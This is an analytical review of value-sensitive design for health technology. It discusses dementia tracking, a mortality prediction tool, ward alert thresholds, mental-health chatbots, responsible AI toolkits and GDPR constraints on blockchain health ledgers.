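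The researchers held a series of focus-group workshops in which participants helped to identify the values and then worked through the dilemmas that arose from their different needs and interests. The approach was procedural. A compromise had authority because the people concerned had reached it together in a fair discussion, and the researchers did not rank safety above privacy, or the reverse, in advance. The participants' conclusions then guided the design. The review says the project demonstrated that participants can resolve such conflicts in practice, but it does not give the resulting rules on who may see a person's location, or when.

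An app that detects unusual movements can offer a compromise between privacy and safety by keeping a person's location private until something seems wrong. But the system has to analyse the person's movements all the time to know what is usual for them. It protects them from a curious relative, but much less from whoever runs the system. A participant who agreed to share their location only when something seemed wrong might not have agreed to this constant analysis.

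Deliberation is also demanding for people with dementia, who may struggle to follow a long argument or to remember at one workshop what they said at the last. A facilitator would have to work hard to keep the philosophers, officials and AI specialists in the project from dominating the discussion. Still, including people with dementia is an achievement, since many projects ask only their relatives. It also gives the designers a chance to hear that social support matters, since someone who goes for a walk with a friend may not need tracking. A team concerned only with balancing safety against privacy could miss this.

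### A mortality prediction tool at Stanford

Cagliero and colleagues (2023) set out to find conflicts before they caused harm. They studied a tool at Stanford that predicts which patients are likely to die within a year. It is meant to prompt advance care planning, in which patients discuss and record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide.

*Developing a delivery science for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2020 paper by the Stanford team, describes the model's prediction of death as a proxy for who might benefit from palliative services such as care planning. On Point's *Smarter health* (2022), a radio programme, reported that the hospital had used the tool for every patient admitted since July 2020, more than 11,000 people, and that the tool had flagged over a fifth of them. In one validation study, 60% of flagged patients died within 12 months.

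So about two in five did not. This kind of error does little harm if it only leads to a conversation about care. Steven Lin, who leads the group that helped introduce the tool, would ideally like every hospital patient to have that conversation. The same error would be a disaster if the hospital used the prediction to decide who gets intensive treatment.

The researchers interviewed 17 people: designers, clinicians, administrators and patients. They didn't ask them to choose from a list of values. Char, in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*, explains the reasoning. Designing an AI system involves a series of decisions, and how people would want each decision made reflects their values. Ethical problems are most likely where groups want different decisions. Cagliero and colleagues call these disagreements "values collisions", and they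 found five:

- how the prediction should enter end-of-life care, and how staff should introduce it
- who should receive the prediction
- how to weigh the tool's benefits against its harms
- whether the design team has a fiduciary duty to patients and clinicians, meaning a duty to put their interests first, as a doctor must
- whether and how to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage, until it is complete

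Patients, clinicians and designers disagreed about who should receive the prediction. The question was still unresolved when On Point covered the tool, as the hospital let doctors decide whether to tell patients that the warning came from an algorithm. Two ethicists on the programme said they would want to know. The presenter wasn't sure, because knowing might distract from the next steps in care.

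Char also reports that patients and designers disagreed about what to do when a prediction was right but care planning was inappropriate, and that clinicians and designers disagreed about using the tool for other purposes. One interviewee described a request to predict which patients would die within 24 hours. The hospital could then keep them under observation without formally admitting them, and their deaths would not count in its figures. The interviewee felt sick at the idea. This example is a good argument for the method, because no test of the model's accuracy would reveal the misuse, and a more accurate model would have made the misuse easier.

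In response, the design team set three priorities. It would look at other ways of fitting the tool into care. It would make clear that it had evaluated the predictions only for identifying patients who needed care planning, not for other uses related to mortality. And it would shield the research from public scrutiny until it had finished studying the tool's effects.

The clarification is the most valuable of these because it gives clinicians grounds to refuse a request like the one above. But it is only a statement, and an administrator who has the scores can ignore it. Shielding the research is harder to defend. Early headlines about a "death predictor" could ruin a useful study, but the hospital was already using the tool on patients, and outside scrutiny is one way for patients to learn about it. The design team also had a stake in the conflict it was settling.

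The change to the care process is difficult to trace to the interviews. The Stanford team had already studied how staff did care planning before it showed doctors any predictions. Stanford Medicine's *HIMSS Davies Award Case Study* (2023) describes a later process in which trained non-physician care coaches talk with patients about care planning without discussing their prognosis. This would ease the first conflict, because patients can say what matters to them without hearing that a computer has predicted their death. But the case study doesn't attribute the change to the ethical analysis. Char also lists as an open question whether recommendations from this method lead to action.

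Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to ethical problems, because designers, doctors and patients won't disagree about a mistaken assumption they all share. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI in palliative care, lists questions that mortality models usually don't address, including whether death is an acceptable proxy for need. A young patient in severe pain may need palliative care for years without being likely to die, and 17 interviewees who had all accepted the tool's purpose might never mention that patient.

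### Choosing when no value wins

Felber and colleagues recommend using value-sensitive design (VSD) and responsible research and innovation (RRI) together in technology for older people, partly because neither can settle every conflict. VSD offers more methods for finding values and redesigning around them, while RRI mainly adds reflexivity and inclusion. RRI scholars welcome conflicting values as a prompt for reflection, but offer little guidance on what to do next.

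There is some evidence that VSD helps in this field. Felber and colleagues cite a system for monitoring people with dementia at night. Professional carers accepted it quickly and protested when the researchers took it away at the end of the project. This suggests that the system suited the carers, but it does not show what the people they were monitoring thought.

Felber and colleagues use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of voluntarist reasons for conflicts that remain after consultation and redesign. When the available reasons don't favour either option, people can commit to treating some consideration as decisive. In this view, the choice isn't arbitrary, because they have thought it through and are willing to stand behind it.

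Felber and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical nursing home robot that chats with residents and leads exercises. Some residents find a cheerful robot infantilising, but others would find a more reserved one rude. Since the design team can't show that one understanding of dignity matters more, it might ask which design is easier to build, which is easier to reverse, and which shares the benefits and burdens more fairly. Software is usually easier to change than hardware, so the team could offer several personalities and let residents choose. It would then have to consider who does the extra work, because carers often expect robots to add to their workload. Felber and colleagues also want the team to explain its reasoning openly and monitor the results so it can revise the decision.

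This is sensible advice, but most of it doesn't need the philosophy. If one design is easier to reverse, that is an ordinary reason to prefer it, so the team had not run out of reasons. Another of their examples is more worrying. They suggest that a team facing a conflict between efficiency and hands-on care could commit to automated pill-sorting because carers are scarce. That settles the conflict in favour of efficiency and treats the shortage of carers as unavoidable, when budget decisions may have caused it. Felber and colleagues themselves point out that economic values often win in this way.

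They also argue that when people commit to different reasons, those of older people should generally take precedence, because older people are the main intended users. This is plausible for a robot that talks to residents, but less clear for a lifting device that could injure the carer's back.

### The missing ethical theory

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made the best-known objection to VSD in 2011, which is that asking people what they value shows a designer what they want, but not what they ought to want. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) quotes her argument that VSD cannot distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". The nurses who want to read their neighbours' records are an example of this problem. So are the 27 relatives who favour continuous tracking, because their number doesn't show that they are entitled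 to it.

VSD doesn't supply the standard a team needs for examining what people say, though its founders can reply that conceptual investigation exists to do that examining. The responsible innovation framework has a similar gap at the level of the whole project. Stilgoe and colleagues deliberately left the ends of innovation open, so a team that deliberates carefully and then chooses a bad end has not broken any of the framework's rules.

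To address this, Manders-Huits proposes combining VSD with an explicit ethical theory, which the team can use to decide which claims count as moral and how to rank them. For the Stanford tool, a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might withhold the prediction from patients if telling them did more harm than good. A deontologist, who starts from duties, might say that patients have a right to know regardless. Each theory gives the team a basis for argument, but the team has to choose a theory first.

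Naomi Jacobs's capability-sensitive design (2020) uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities that every person needs for a decent life, including bodily health, close relationships and control over one's surroundings. A design is good if it gives people real opportunities to achieve these things, which depends on their circumstances as well as on the technology. For example, an app that gives everyone the same access does not give the same capability to someone who can't read the screen. Judging designs by these opportunities is a strength of the theory, because people who have learned to expect little may ask for little in an interview.

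Capability-sensitive design is less helpful with the tracking app. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon explain that it would support freedom over safety if freedom did more for the person's capabilities. But Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes both health and control over one's surroundings, and she does not think that plenty of one makes up for too little of the other. The theory can establish that the father's wish to walk alone is more than a whim, but the team still has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

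Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred design uses care ethics as its standard, which emphasises the quality of the relationship between carer and patient. Designers look at a particular care practice and ask how a robot would affect the carer's attentiveness, responsibility and competence, and the patient's response to the care. For example, a robot that lifts a patient by itself takes the carer out of the encounter, but a powered suit worn by the carer keeps the two in contact. This gives designers much more specific guidance than a general instruction to respect dignity. The approach suits bedside care best and is less useful to a team designing a system for checking doctors' certificates.

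Virtue ethics is about what traits make a good person and what makes a good life. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has applied it to emerging technologies, including robots and surveillance, drawing on Aristotelian, Buddhist and Confucian traditions. Reijers and Gordijn combined virtue ethics with VSD in a study of military drones, focusing more on the practices around the drones than on the machines.

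To give software designers something they could use, Conwill and colleagues documented seven design patterns for social media that embody virtues from Catholic Social Teaching. They then interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who generally agreed that the patterns reflected the intended virtues. This is evidence that designers can turn a moral tradition into product features. It doesn't show that the features make users more virtuous, or that people outside the tradition would accept that tradition as a basis for their health service.

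Felber and colleagues make two arguments against relying on any ethical theory to resolve value conflicts. First, choosing a theory can be as arbitrary as choosing a value. Second, a theory fixed in advance may lead designers to override the people they set out to hear. This is a particular danger with older people, whom designers have so often misunderstood. A care ethicist might, for instance, insist on human contact for a resident who would prefer a nice robot to an unpleasant carer. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon add the practical objection that a solution based on a theory will persuade only those who find the theory persuasive.

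The second argument is better, but it doesn't show that a team can avoid making moral assumptions. Choosing a 10% cut-off for a value dam means taking a view on how much protection a minority deserves, and giving each workshop participant an equal say means taking a view on equality. People can object to these views only if the team states them.

A team can also combine the two approaches by letting moral principles set the limits and consulting people about the choices within them. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon cite a study of kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues (2020) as an example of this hybrid. In a kidney exchange, an algorithm matches patients who have willing but incompatible donors, so that they can receive kidneys from one another's donors. The researchers asked members of the public which of two patients should get a kidney. They used the answers only to choose between sets of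 matches that would produce the same number of transplants, so public opinion could not reduce the number of people who got a kidney.

For the dementia app, the limits might be that nobody tracks a person in secret and that a person who can understand the choice may refuse tracking. Relatives and people with dementia could then work out the alerts and time limits together. These two limits would not settle the earlier case of the father with advanced dementia who tries to take off his tracking device. His daughter may see this as a symptom and his care worker as a refusal, and capability theory, care ethics and a survey of 40 people could each support either view.

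## Turning values into requirements for medical AI

Even after a team has settled its conflicts, a value such as "respect patients' privacy" is too vague for a programmer to build from or a tester to check. In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, which translates values into norms, and norms into design requirements that someone can check.

### From value to norm to requirement

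The team first has to decide what the value means, because an engineer who hears only the word "privacy" will pick one meaning, probably without noticing. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three conceptions of privacy and how each would change an e-health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where patients choose who receives what, and a database that records their choices and allows changes. If privacy means that information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to their doctor but not their employer, the designers have to find out what people consider fitting before they build anything.

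A norm states what a technology should do in its setting to support a value, and a requirement makes that norm specific enough to build and test. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) breaks privacy into three norms: people give informed consent, their data stay confidential, and they can have the data erased. The requirement for consent is that people opt in before the system processes their data, and the requirement for confidentiality is encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting them.

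The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture in which Van de Poel illustrated his approach with hens. He went from animal welfare to the norm of enough living space, and from there to at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check these requirements with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is less than a sheet of A4 paper, and nobody could deduce that figure from the idea of animal welfare. An audience member asked whether a designer who cares about hens should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach doesn't cover it.

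Each lower item in the hierarchy is there for the sake of the one above it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four ways the two can be related: the lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. A team can also work upwards by asking what a feature is for. Suppose the ward software records how quickly each nurse answers an alert. The record serves patients if its purpose is to find out when the ward needs more staff, but if managers want it for appraisals, the team should say that it serves something else.

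Because no step follows logically from the one before, the team should record what it chose at each step, why, who took part, and which alternatives it rejected. Otherwise, someone testing the system two years later will know that the limit is four hours but not whether there was a reason for choosing four. The record also helps show where people disagree. A nurse and a patient may agree that staff should hear about a problem "in time" and disagree only about the number of hours, which is much easier to discuss than safety in general.

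*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) builds on this kind of translation but acknowledges that a team must redo it for every application, that it takes considerable expertise, and that it may produce different results. The translation also favours what people can measure. A hospital can measure how quickly a nurse answers an alert far more easily than whether the nurse was kind.

### Setting the alert

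In an invented example, the vendor of the hospital group's ward software has improved its model. The wards still have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, and the hospital can choose between two settings. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients the software flags, and specificity is the share of the other patients it does not flag.

| | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
|---|---|---|
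| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Deteriorating patients found | 40 | 30 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 61% |

The sensitive setting finds 10 more patients who are getting worse, which serves their welfare. The quiet setting helps nurses stay calm and concentrate, and lets everyone else sleep. When the software misses someone, most of the harm falls on that patient and the family, although a nurse on an ordinary round may still notice in time. False alarms burden nurses most, but they also affect patients who are woken at 3 a.m. for an unnecessary blood pressure check, and the patient next door whose nurse is busy doing it.

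Suppose that missing one patient is as bad as $r$ false alarms. The sensitive setting then does less harm when

$$10r + 95 < 20r + 19$$

which means that $r$ must be greater than 7.6. Most people would put $r$ far higher than that, so the sensitive setting seems to win easily. But the calculation assumes that nurses respond to every alert. If they respond to a share $a$ of alerts at the sensitive setting and a share $b$ at the quiet one, the sensitive setting gets help to more patients only when

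$$40a > 30b$$

The response rate at the sensitive setting must therefore be more than three quarters of the rate at the quiet one. Nurses who learn that seven alerts in ten are false may well respond less often than this. The vendor can't supply $a$ and $b$, because they depend on the ward, so the hospital has to measure them in a trial.

If the hospital chooses the sensitive setting, part of its hierarchy might look like this:

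| Value | Norm | Requirement | Judgement to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Staff learn that a patient is getting worse in time to help | The software flags at least 80% of deteriorating patients at least four hours beforehand | Why four hours is enough, and who accepted that it may miss one patient in five |
| Calmness | Nurses can answer alerts without neglecting other patients | The software raises no more than 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients | Whether the night nurses agreed to this number |
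| Freedom from bias | No group of patients gets much worse protection | The software flags at least 75% of deteriorating patients in each listed group | Who chose the groups and the 75% |
| Accountability | Somebody answers for each alert | A named nurse responds within 15 minutes, or the alert goes to the doctor on call | Who responds when the ward is short of staff |

To make these requirements testable, the team must also define "deteriorating", perhaps as a cardiac arrest, a death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. It should then test the software on its own ward records that the developers have never seen.

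The results for each group need to be checked separately because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have dementia, and 10 of these are among the 50 who deteriorate. The software finds 35 of the 40 deteriorating patients without dementia but only five of the 10 with it. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, so the software meets the first requirement, but it misses half of the deteriorating patients with dementia, who may be least able to say that they feel worse.

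Ten patients are too few to judge by, however, because finding five of the ten is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 19% to 81%. To estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would need about 60 deteriorating patients with dementia, which means the records of about 6,000 patients. A requirement that covers many small groups may be impossible to test at one hospital, and the team should check this before it signs the contract.

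Equal sensitivity is also just one idea of fairness. If the vendor achieved 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, an alert would be right 47% of the time for patients with dementia and 27% of the time for other patients, because patients with dementia deteriorate more often. A nurse might reasonably say that an alert should be equally likely to be right for every patient. The software can't satisfy both ideas at these settings, so the team has to choose one and record its reasons.

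Even a model that meets all its accuracy targets may not help patients. *Research progress of artificial intelligence applications in obstetrics*, a review from November 2026, distinguishes technical validity from clinical utility and from benefit to patients. It found much more consistent evidence on technical performance than on whether AI improves outcomes for mothers or babies. The hospital therefore needs at least one requirement for patient outcomes, such as fewer cardiac arrests on the wards during a trial.

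### When the behaviour comes from data

In ordinary software, a programmer can write a rule that sends an unanswered alert to the doctor on call, but no rule can make a learned model find 80% of deteriorating patients, because the model's sensitivity depends on its training data as well as its design. This makes VSD harder to apply. So do the hidden bias and later changes that Umbrello and van de Poel warn about, since a model can meet its requirements at launch and fail them a year later.

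Part of their answer is to fill the middle level of the hierarchy with norms written for AI. They take seven from earlier work by Luciano Floridi and colleagues on AI for social good:

- Test requirements in small steps, from the laboratory to the outside world.
- Prevent people from manipulating the system through its inputs.
- Fit interventions to the people who receive them, who may ignore or change them.
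- Fit explanations to the people who receive them, and make the system's purpose known.
- Protect privacy and respect the consent that people gave.
- Remove irrelevant variables and their stand-ins, unless they support inclusion, safety or another ethical aim.
- Leave people able to make their own sense of things.

The exception in the sixth norm matters because, if the hospital deletes every mention of dementia to avoid bias, it can no longer check whether the software misses patients with dementia.

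Umbrello and van de Poel also separate values that a design should promote from values that it must respect. They take the values to promote from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health and well-being, and turn them into criteria to meet as far as possible. The values to respect are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which come from a European Union expert group. These mostly become limits that every acceptable design must stay within. For the ward software, finding more deteriorating patients would be a criterion, and the 75% minimum for each group would be a limit. The team would add values from its own interviews and keep checking all the values after release.

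Their worked example is Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that Germany's disease control agency launched in April 2020. Volunteers shared their age, weight, postcode and readings such as heart rate and sleep. Software looked for signs of infection and mapped them by postcode. Umbrello and van de Poel go through four phases: analysing the context, identifying values, writing requirements and building prototypes. The value to promote is health. They translate prevention of harm into norms on privacy and on irrelevant variables, and then translate those norms into technical requirements.

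The context analysis reveals problems that such requirements can't solve. An employer might make a voluntary app compulsory, or people who feel protected by it might stop keeping their distance from others. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend testing both the technology and people's behaviour in a series of progressively larger trials, much like those for new drugs. Because of the emergency, the agency had released the app without such trials.

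The example shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method improves a design, because Umbrello and van de Poel applied it to an app that already existed. Some of their concerns also fit a different kind of app. They worry that people might switch off their phones to hide whom they had met, but that is a problem for contact-tracing apps, and Datenspende, as they describe it, mapped symptoms. The goal of "good health and well-being" fits almost any medical product, so it won't help a team choose between two of them. Umbrello and van de Poel themselves warn that companies can use such goals to legitimise AI that ignores basic ethical principles.

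Capasso and Umbrello (2021), in *Responsible nudging for social good*, applied the same four phases to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In 2019 Alexa began giving users in Britain health advice from the National Health Service. In the United States, Amazon and six health companies announced functions for scheduling appointments, tracking symptoms and delivering personalised "health nudges". A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. Capasso and Umbrello worry that the company that steers patients may want something different from what benefits them. They cite a pilot study in Staffordshire that found a greater sense of independence among patients, but note that there is little research on whether digital nudges improve healthcare.

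This analysis also came after the product. Its treatment of fairness shows how part of a value can get lost when it is translated into norms and then requirements. Capasso and Umbrello worry that Alexa could widen the gap between people who can afford such devices and people who can't, but they translate fairness through the norms on manipulation and irrelevant variables. Amazon could satisfy both norms without helping a patient who can't afford the device. Checking whether each requirement serves fairness wouldn't reveal the omission, because each one does. To find it, a team has to start from the value and ask which of the concerns under it still have no requirement.

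### Explanations for clinicians and patients

Explicability is among the hardest values to turn into a requirement. For *What is the future of artificial intelligence in obstetrics?* (2023), Fischer, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 13 Dutch gynaecologists about imaginary AI models. According to *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, the models would diagnose a lack of oxygen in babies during labour, help decide when to discharge women with preterm labour, and personalise treatment for diabetes in pregnancy.

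The gynaecologists expected AI to be useful because it would surpass human abilities, especially at finding complex patterns in large amounts of information. But before trusting a model, they wanted to understand which factors it used and how each affected the prediction. Fischer and colleagues call this a paradox, since a model is most valuable where people can't do what it does. They found another paradox in that the gynaecologists saw the value of including many factors but believed that only humans should consider certain facts about a patient's circumstances.

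As with the sepsis detection tool, asking what an explanation is for can ease the first paradox. If doctors want to catch mistakes, the software could show which measurements raised the score most and when staff took them, so that a doctor notices an outdated blood pressure reading. If doctors want to know whether to rely on the model at all, they will learn more from a good trial than from any explanation, and Fischer and colleagues suggest building trust through randomised trials and clinical guidelines. Doctors don't need to follow the whole calculation for either purpose. Some of the paradox remains, though, because a short list of measurements leaves out how the model combines them, and that combination may be exactly what the doctor has missed.

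The second paradox leads to a list of inputs that the model may not use. For example, a doctor might consider that a woman has nobody at home to help her, while the hospital decides that no model should use that fact to score her. The team would still have to check for other data that reveal the same fact.

Other clinicians put more weight on evidence than on explanations. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch and Kerasidou (2024) studied British obstetricians' and midwives' views of AI that reads traces of a baby's heartbeat during labour. These participants cared most about accurate and efficient risk assessment, and wanted to evaluate the tool's reliability on their own terms. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a June 2026 study with 22 interviews, trust depended on accuracy, testing on local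 patients, the institution's endorsement and clear accountability. The hospital can provide most of these even if the vendor reveals little about the model. Physicians in Jordan were more concerned with legal liability and pharmacists with doses and drug interactions, so a single explanation screen for all staff may not serve either group well.

Hospitals that want explanations for an AI system's predictions should require them in the contract. In July 2026, *Artificial intelligence for early prediction of gestational diabetes mellitus and preeclampsia* reported that only a small proportion of the AI studies it reviewed used techniques for explaining predictions.

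*Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real-time artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (August 2026) describes interviews about software that marks possible findings on a screen while a doctor examines the bowel. One patient thought it unhealthy for patients to lie there watching marks they didn't understand, and another said the marks made you curious and worried. Participants felt that information about AI should be proportionate to its consequences. A hospital could therefore require a leaflet to mention the software when it only helps the doctor look, and require the doctor to explain its role in person when it changes the treatment.

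### Language models that someone else trained

A hospital team that builds a chatbot on a general-purpose language model has no say over the training data, and the supplier may replace the model at any time. The team still chooses the task, the instructions, the data the model may read, the tests it must pass, and the point at which a person takes over. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) proposes requirements that such a team can check without knowing what happens inside the system, because they apply only to its inputs and outputs.

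Yoo, Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, made all five choices when they built Zenny, a chatbot for people managing their own depression. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. In online interviews lasting about an hour, 17 US adults diagnosed with depression tried Zenny and discussed it. The researchers identified five values from the interviews: informational support, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and crisis management.

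The researchers limited the task to four situations based on strategies that people with depression had reported as helpful: setting small goals, telling a trusted person about the illness, getting out of the house, and looking for a new therapist. They left out crises because they considered current chatbots ill-equipped to handle them. Participants brought up crises anyway. A hospital should expect the same, since it can't stop a patient who came for advice on daily goals from mentioning suicide.

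The researchers instructed the model to act as a mental health chatbot and gave it the situation and the conversation so far. A hospital could also instruct it not to recommend changes to medication. Instructions are easy to change, but the model may not always follow them, so the hospital has to test each one.

Two of the values conflict over data access. Participants wanted advice that fitted their own lives, which requires personal information, but seven of the 17 expressed significant concerns about privacy. The hospital might let the chatbot read a patient's care plan but not the therapist's notes, and only after the patient opts in.

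Before the interviews, the researchers tested many variations of the questions participants might ask, to make sure that the chatbot didn't give problematic answers. One participant's earlier experience with ChatGPT shows why such tests matter. When she asked what percentage of people with borderline personality disorder, one of her own diagnoses, die by suicide, it answered around 80%. She suspected it had confused attempts with deaths. A newer model may be less likely to make this mistake, but the hospital should test for it, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

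An interviewer was also present throughout. When one participant became agitated while talking about family, the interviewer paused the session, asked whether they wanted to continue and reminded them where to find help. Patients using a chatbot alone at night have no interviewer, so the hospital has to decide who will take over if they become agitated.

The study is better as a guide to these choices than as a survey of what people with depression value. All the participants had used AI chatbots before and were told to ask for advice in the situations they were given, so it isn't surprising that they valued information. The researchers also interpreted the interviews with earlier work on values in mind.

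*The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) offers a format for the resulting requirements, in which each one names the situation, what the technology does and the value behind it. Developers draft requirements while outside participants sort the values, and then both groups revise the requirements together. An invented example might read: "When a message suggests a risk of suicide, the chatbot stops giving advice and connects the patient to the nurse on call within two minutes, for the sake of crisis management."

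Because a language model may answer the same message differently each time, testers need to send each message many times. If the chatbot passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the team can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 successful tests, this limit is 1%, but it applies only to messages like those in the test. If the testers always mention suicide directly, they learn little about how the system responds to a patient who writes that their family would manage better without them. People who have been through a crisis could help write more realistic messages.

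Handing conversations over to a nurse has the same problem as the ward alert. A chatbot that transfers every sad message will overwhelm the nurse, and patients may stop confiding in it. The team therefore needs to set limits on both unnecessary and missed transfers.

Some patients won't want to use the chatbot. *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and 'Glue Ear' Diagnosis*, an October 2026 survey of clinicians and service users, invited comments on what would make AI more acceptable. One respondent wanted to be able to opt in or out, and another wanted clear limits on reliance on AI and continued human control and responsibility. Single comments can't show how common these wishes are, but they are easy to turn into requirements. For example, patients who decline the chatbot could phone a nurse instead, with a maximum waiting time, so that they still get help.

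### Adding VSD to developers' toolkits

Many developers of medical AI will never read about VSD, but they may use a responsible AI toolkit, such as a deck of cards or a website that reminds them to consider fairness or security. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested two such toolkits in four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers. Participants matched the 20 cards in a Nokia toolkit to VSD's thirteen values. They also used these cards and a seven-card MIT toolkit to list what a team should do to make an imaginary health chatbot responsible.

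The participants and the researchers agreed on the main value behind 17 of the 20 Nokia cards. The researchers conclude that the values of VSD and responsible AI largely align, but the agreed matches covered only six of the thirteen VSD values, most often accountability and trust. Almost all participants struggled with the values of calmness and courtesy, which they found unfamiliar.

Participants came up with 153 ideas using the Nokia toolkit and 77 using MIT's, but Nokia's had nearly three times as many cards. That works out to about eight ideas per card for Nokia's and about 11 for MIT's. Participants thought Nokia's open questions were better for group discussion and MIT's examples were better for learning. They disliked advice that was too general to act on. One participant said they had not considered the many issues listed on the cards and had not had time to.

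Sadek and colleagues drew six guidelines for people who make toolkits:

- Ask open questions that people without technical training can help to answer.
- Include examples and case studies, and mention the people affected, to increase empathy.
- Make the toolkit general and easy to navigate, so that teams can return to it throughout a project.
- Respond to what users write. Participants complained that the Nokia toolkit would praise any answer.
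- Produce a readable record that the whole team can use later.
- Build values into the recommendations, so that developers have less to think about.

The fifth guideline suits the values hierarchy well, because a saved record can hold the reasons for each decision. The last guideline is riskier. Sadek and colleagues offer it as a stopgap until developers are able or willing to consider the values themselves, and busy developers may do more for patients this way than if they ignored values. But the toolkit's makers have then already made some of the judgements that van de Poel wants designers to make openly. They may also have missed some values. No agreed match in the workshops involved calmness, and a team that relied on such a toolkit for the ward alert might never think to limit false alarms.

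## Turning values into requirements for health ledgers

Developers of a learned model have to turn a value into something a tester can check, whereas ledger developers often start from what the technology already does. A ledger keeps entries permanently, shows every member the same record, and runs without a central operator. Developers can easily mistake these properties for what patients value. For example, *A Blockchain-Based Dynamic Consent Architecture to Support Clinical Genomic Data Sharing (ConsentChain)* (2021) presents blockchain's immutability, transparency and accountability as answers to patients' concerns about trust, misuse and traceability.

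Patients don't value immutability for its own sake. A permanent record can help show a patient that the hospital hasn't hidden a mistake, but it becomes an obstacle if the same patient wants a false diagnosis removed. A ledger's properties therefore belong at the bottom of a values hierarchy, as possible means, and the team has to check each one against the values above it.

### Permanence, correction and erasure

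The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data corrected and, in many circumstances, erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, published draft guidance on blockchain in April 2025. After a public consultation, it adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July 2026. The guidelines don't change the law, but a European health team would need a good reason to ignore them because the EDPB's member authorities may investigate the team's work.

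The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that removing a ledger entry is very hard, but holds that this excuses no one from complying with the law. Its report on the consultation lists the view that immutability overrides the GDPR as one of respondents' misinterpretations (EDPB, 2026).

The right to correction is easier to build in than the right to erasure. In some cases, the EDPB allows teams to correct a record by adding a new entry that cancels the old one. This works for a wrong blood test result, but not for correcting the older trans man's recorded sex. If a correction requires erasure, the team has to treat it as an erasure request.

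When a patient's data is erased, whatever stays on the ledger must become anonymous, so that nobody can link it to the patient by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The team has to arrange this before launch. Otherwise, the EDPB warns, the members may have to delete the whole ledger to comply with the law. The EDPB also recommends other tools for anyone who doesn't need a ledger's strong protection against alteration.

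### Shared visibility and confidentiality

Advocates of ledgers describe shared visibility as transparency. Patients who ask for transparency usually want to see what organisations do with their data. A ledger on which every member can read every entry lets them do this, but it also lets more organisations see information about them, which they are not asking for.

Keeping medical files off the ledger only partly solves this, because an entry can still reveal an illness, as in Chris's liver disease trial. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* warns that records of granting and revoking consent can be similarly revealing. The EDPB therefore counts codes and account addresses as personal data whenever they can identify someone. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a blanket exemption for such identifiers, but the EDPB refused.

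A team can turn this into a requirement by separating permission to read entries from the ability to check them for changes. The patient can see every use of their own file, the hospital can read the entries it must act on, and the care home cannot read the remaining entries but can verify that nobody has altered them.

### Someone to hold responsible

Removing the intermediary makes sense if the intermediary charges too much or might cheat. In healthcare, it can also remove the only person a patient could complain to, and almost everyone in the English focus groups wanted such a person.

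The GDPR also needs somebody to answer for the data. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. On a public ledger, the people running the computers may make some of these decisions together without an organisation to represent them, and the EDPB strongly encourages them to form one. On a permissioned ledger, an authority decides who may join. The EDPB tells organisations to favour permissioned ledgers and to document their reasons if they choose another kind. It kept this advice despite objections in the consultation, because permissioned ledgers make it easier to allocate responsibility.

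However, an authority that admits members, sets the rules and answers complaints is itself an intermediary. For the hospital, the family doctor's practice and the care home, the main remaining benefit of a ledger is that no single member can secretly change the record. They may still want a ledger for that reason, but they can't also advertise it as a system that nobody runs.

They might require that a patient can take any complaint about an entry to one named organisation, which must reply within five working days and whose decision binds the other two organisations.

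### Design choices and their costs

On a public ledger, thousands of strangers may hold copies, so a few of them can't easily rewrite the history. But the hospital can't choose those strangers or make them delete anything, and some will be outside the EU, so further rules apply to transferring data to them. A permissioned ledger avoids most of these problems but has fewer copies, which makes collusion easier. The three organisations could give another copy to a group with different interests, such as a patients' association, if it could afford to run and secure the copy.

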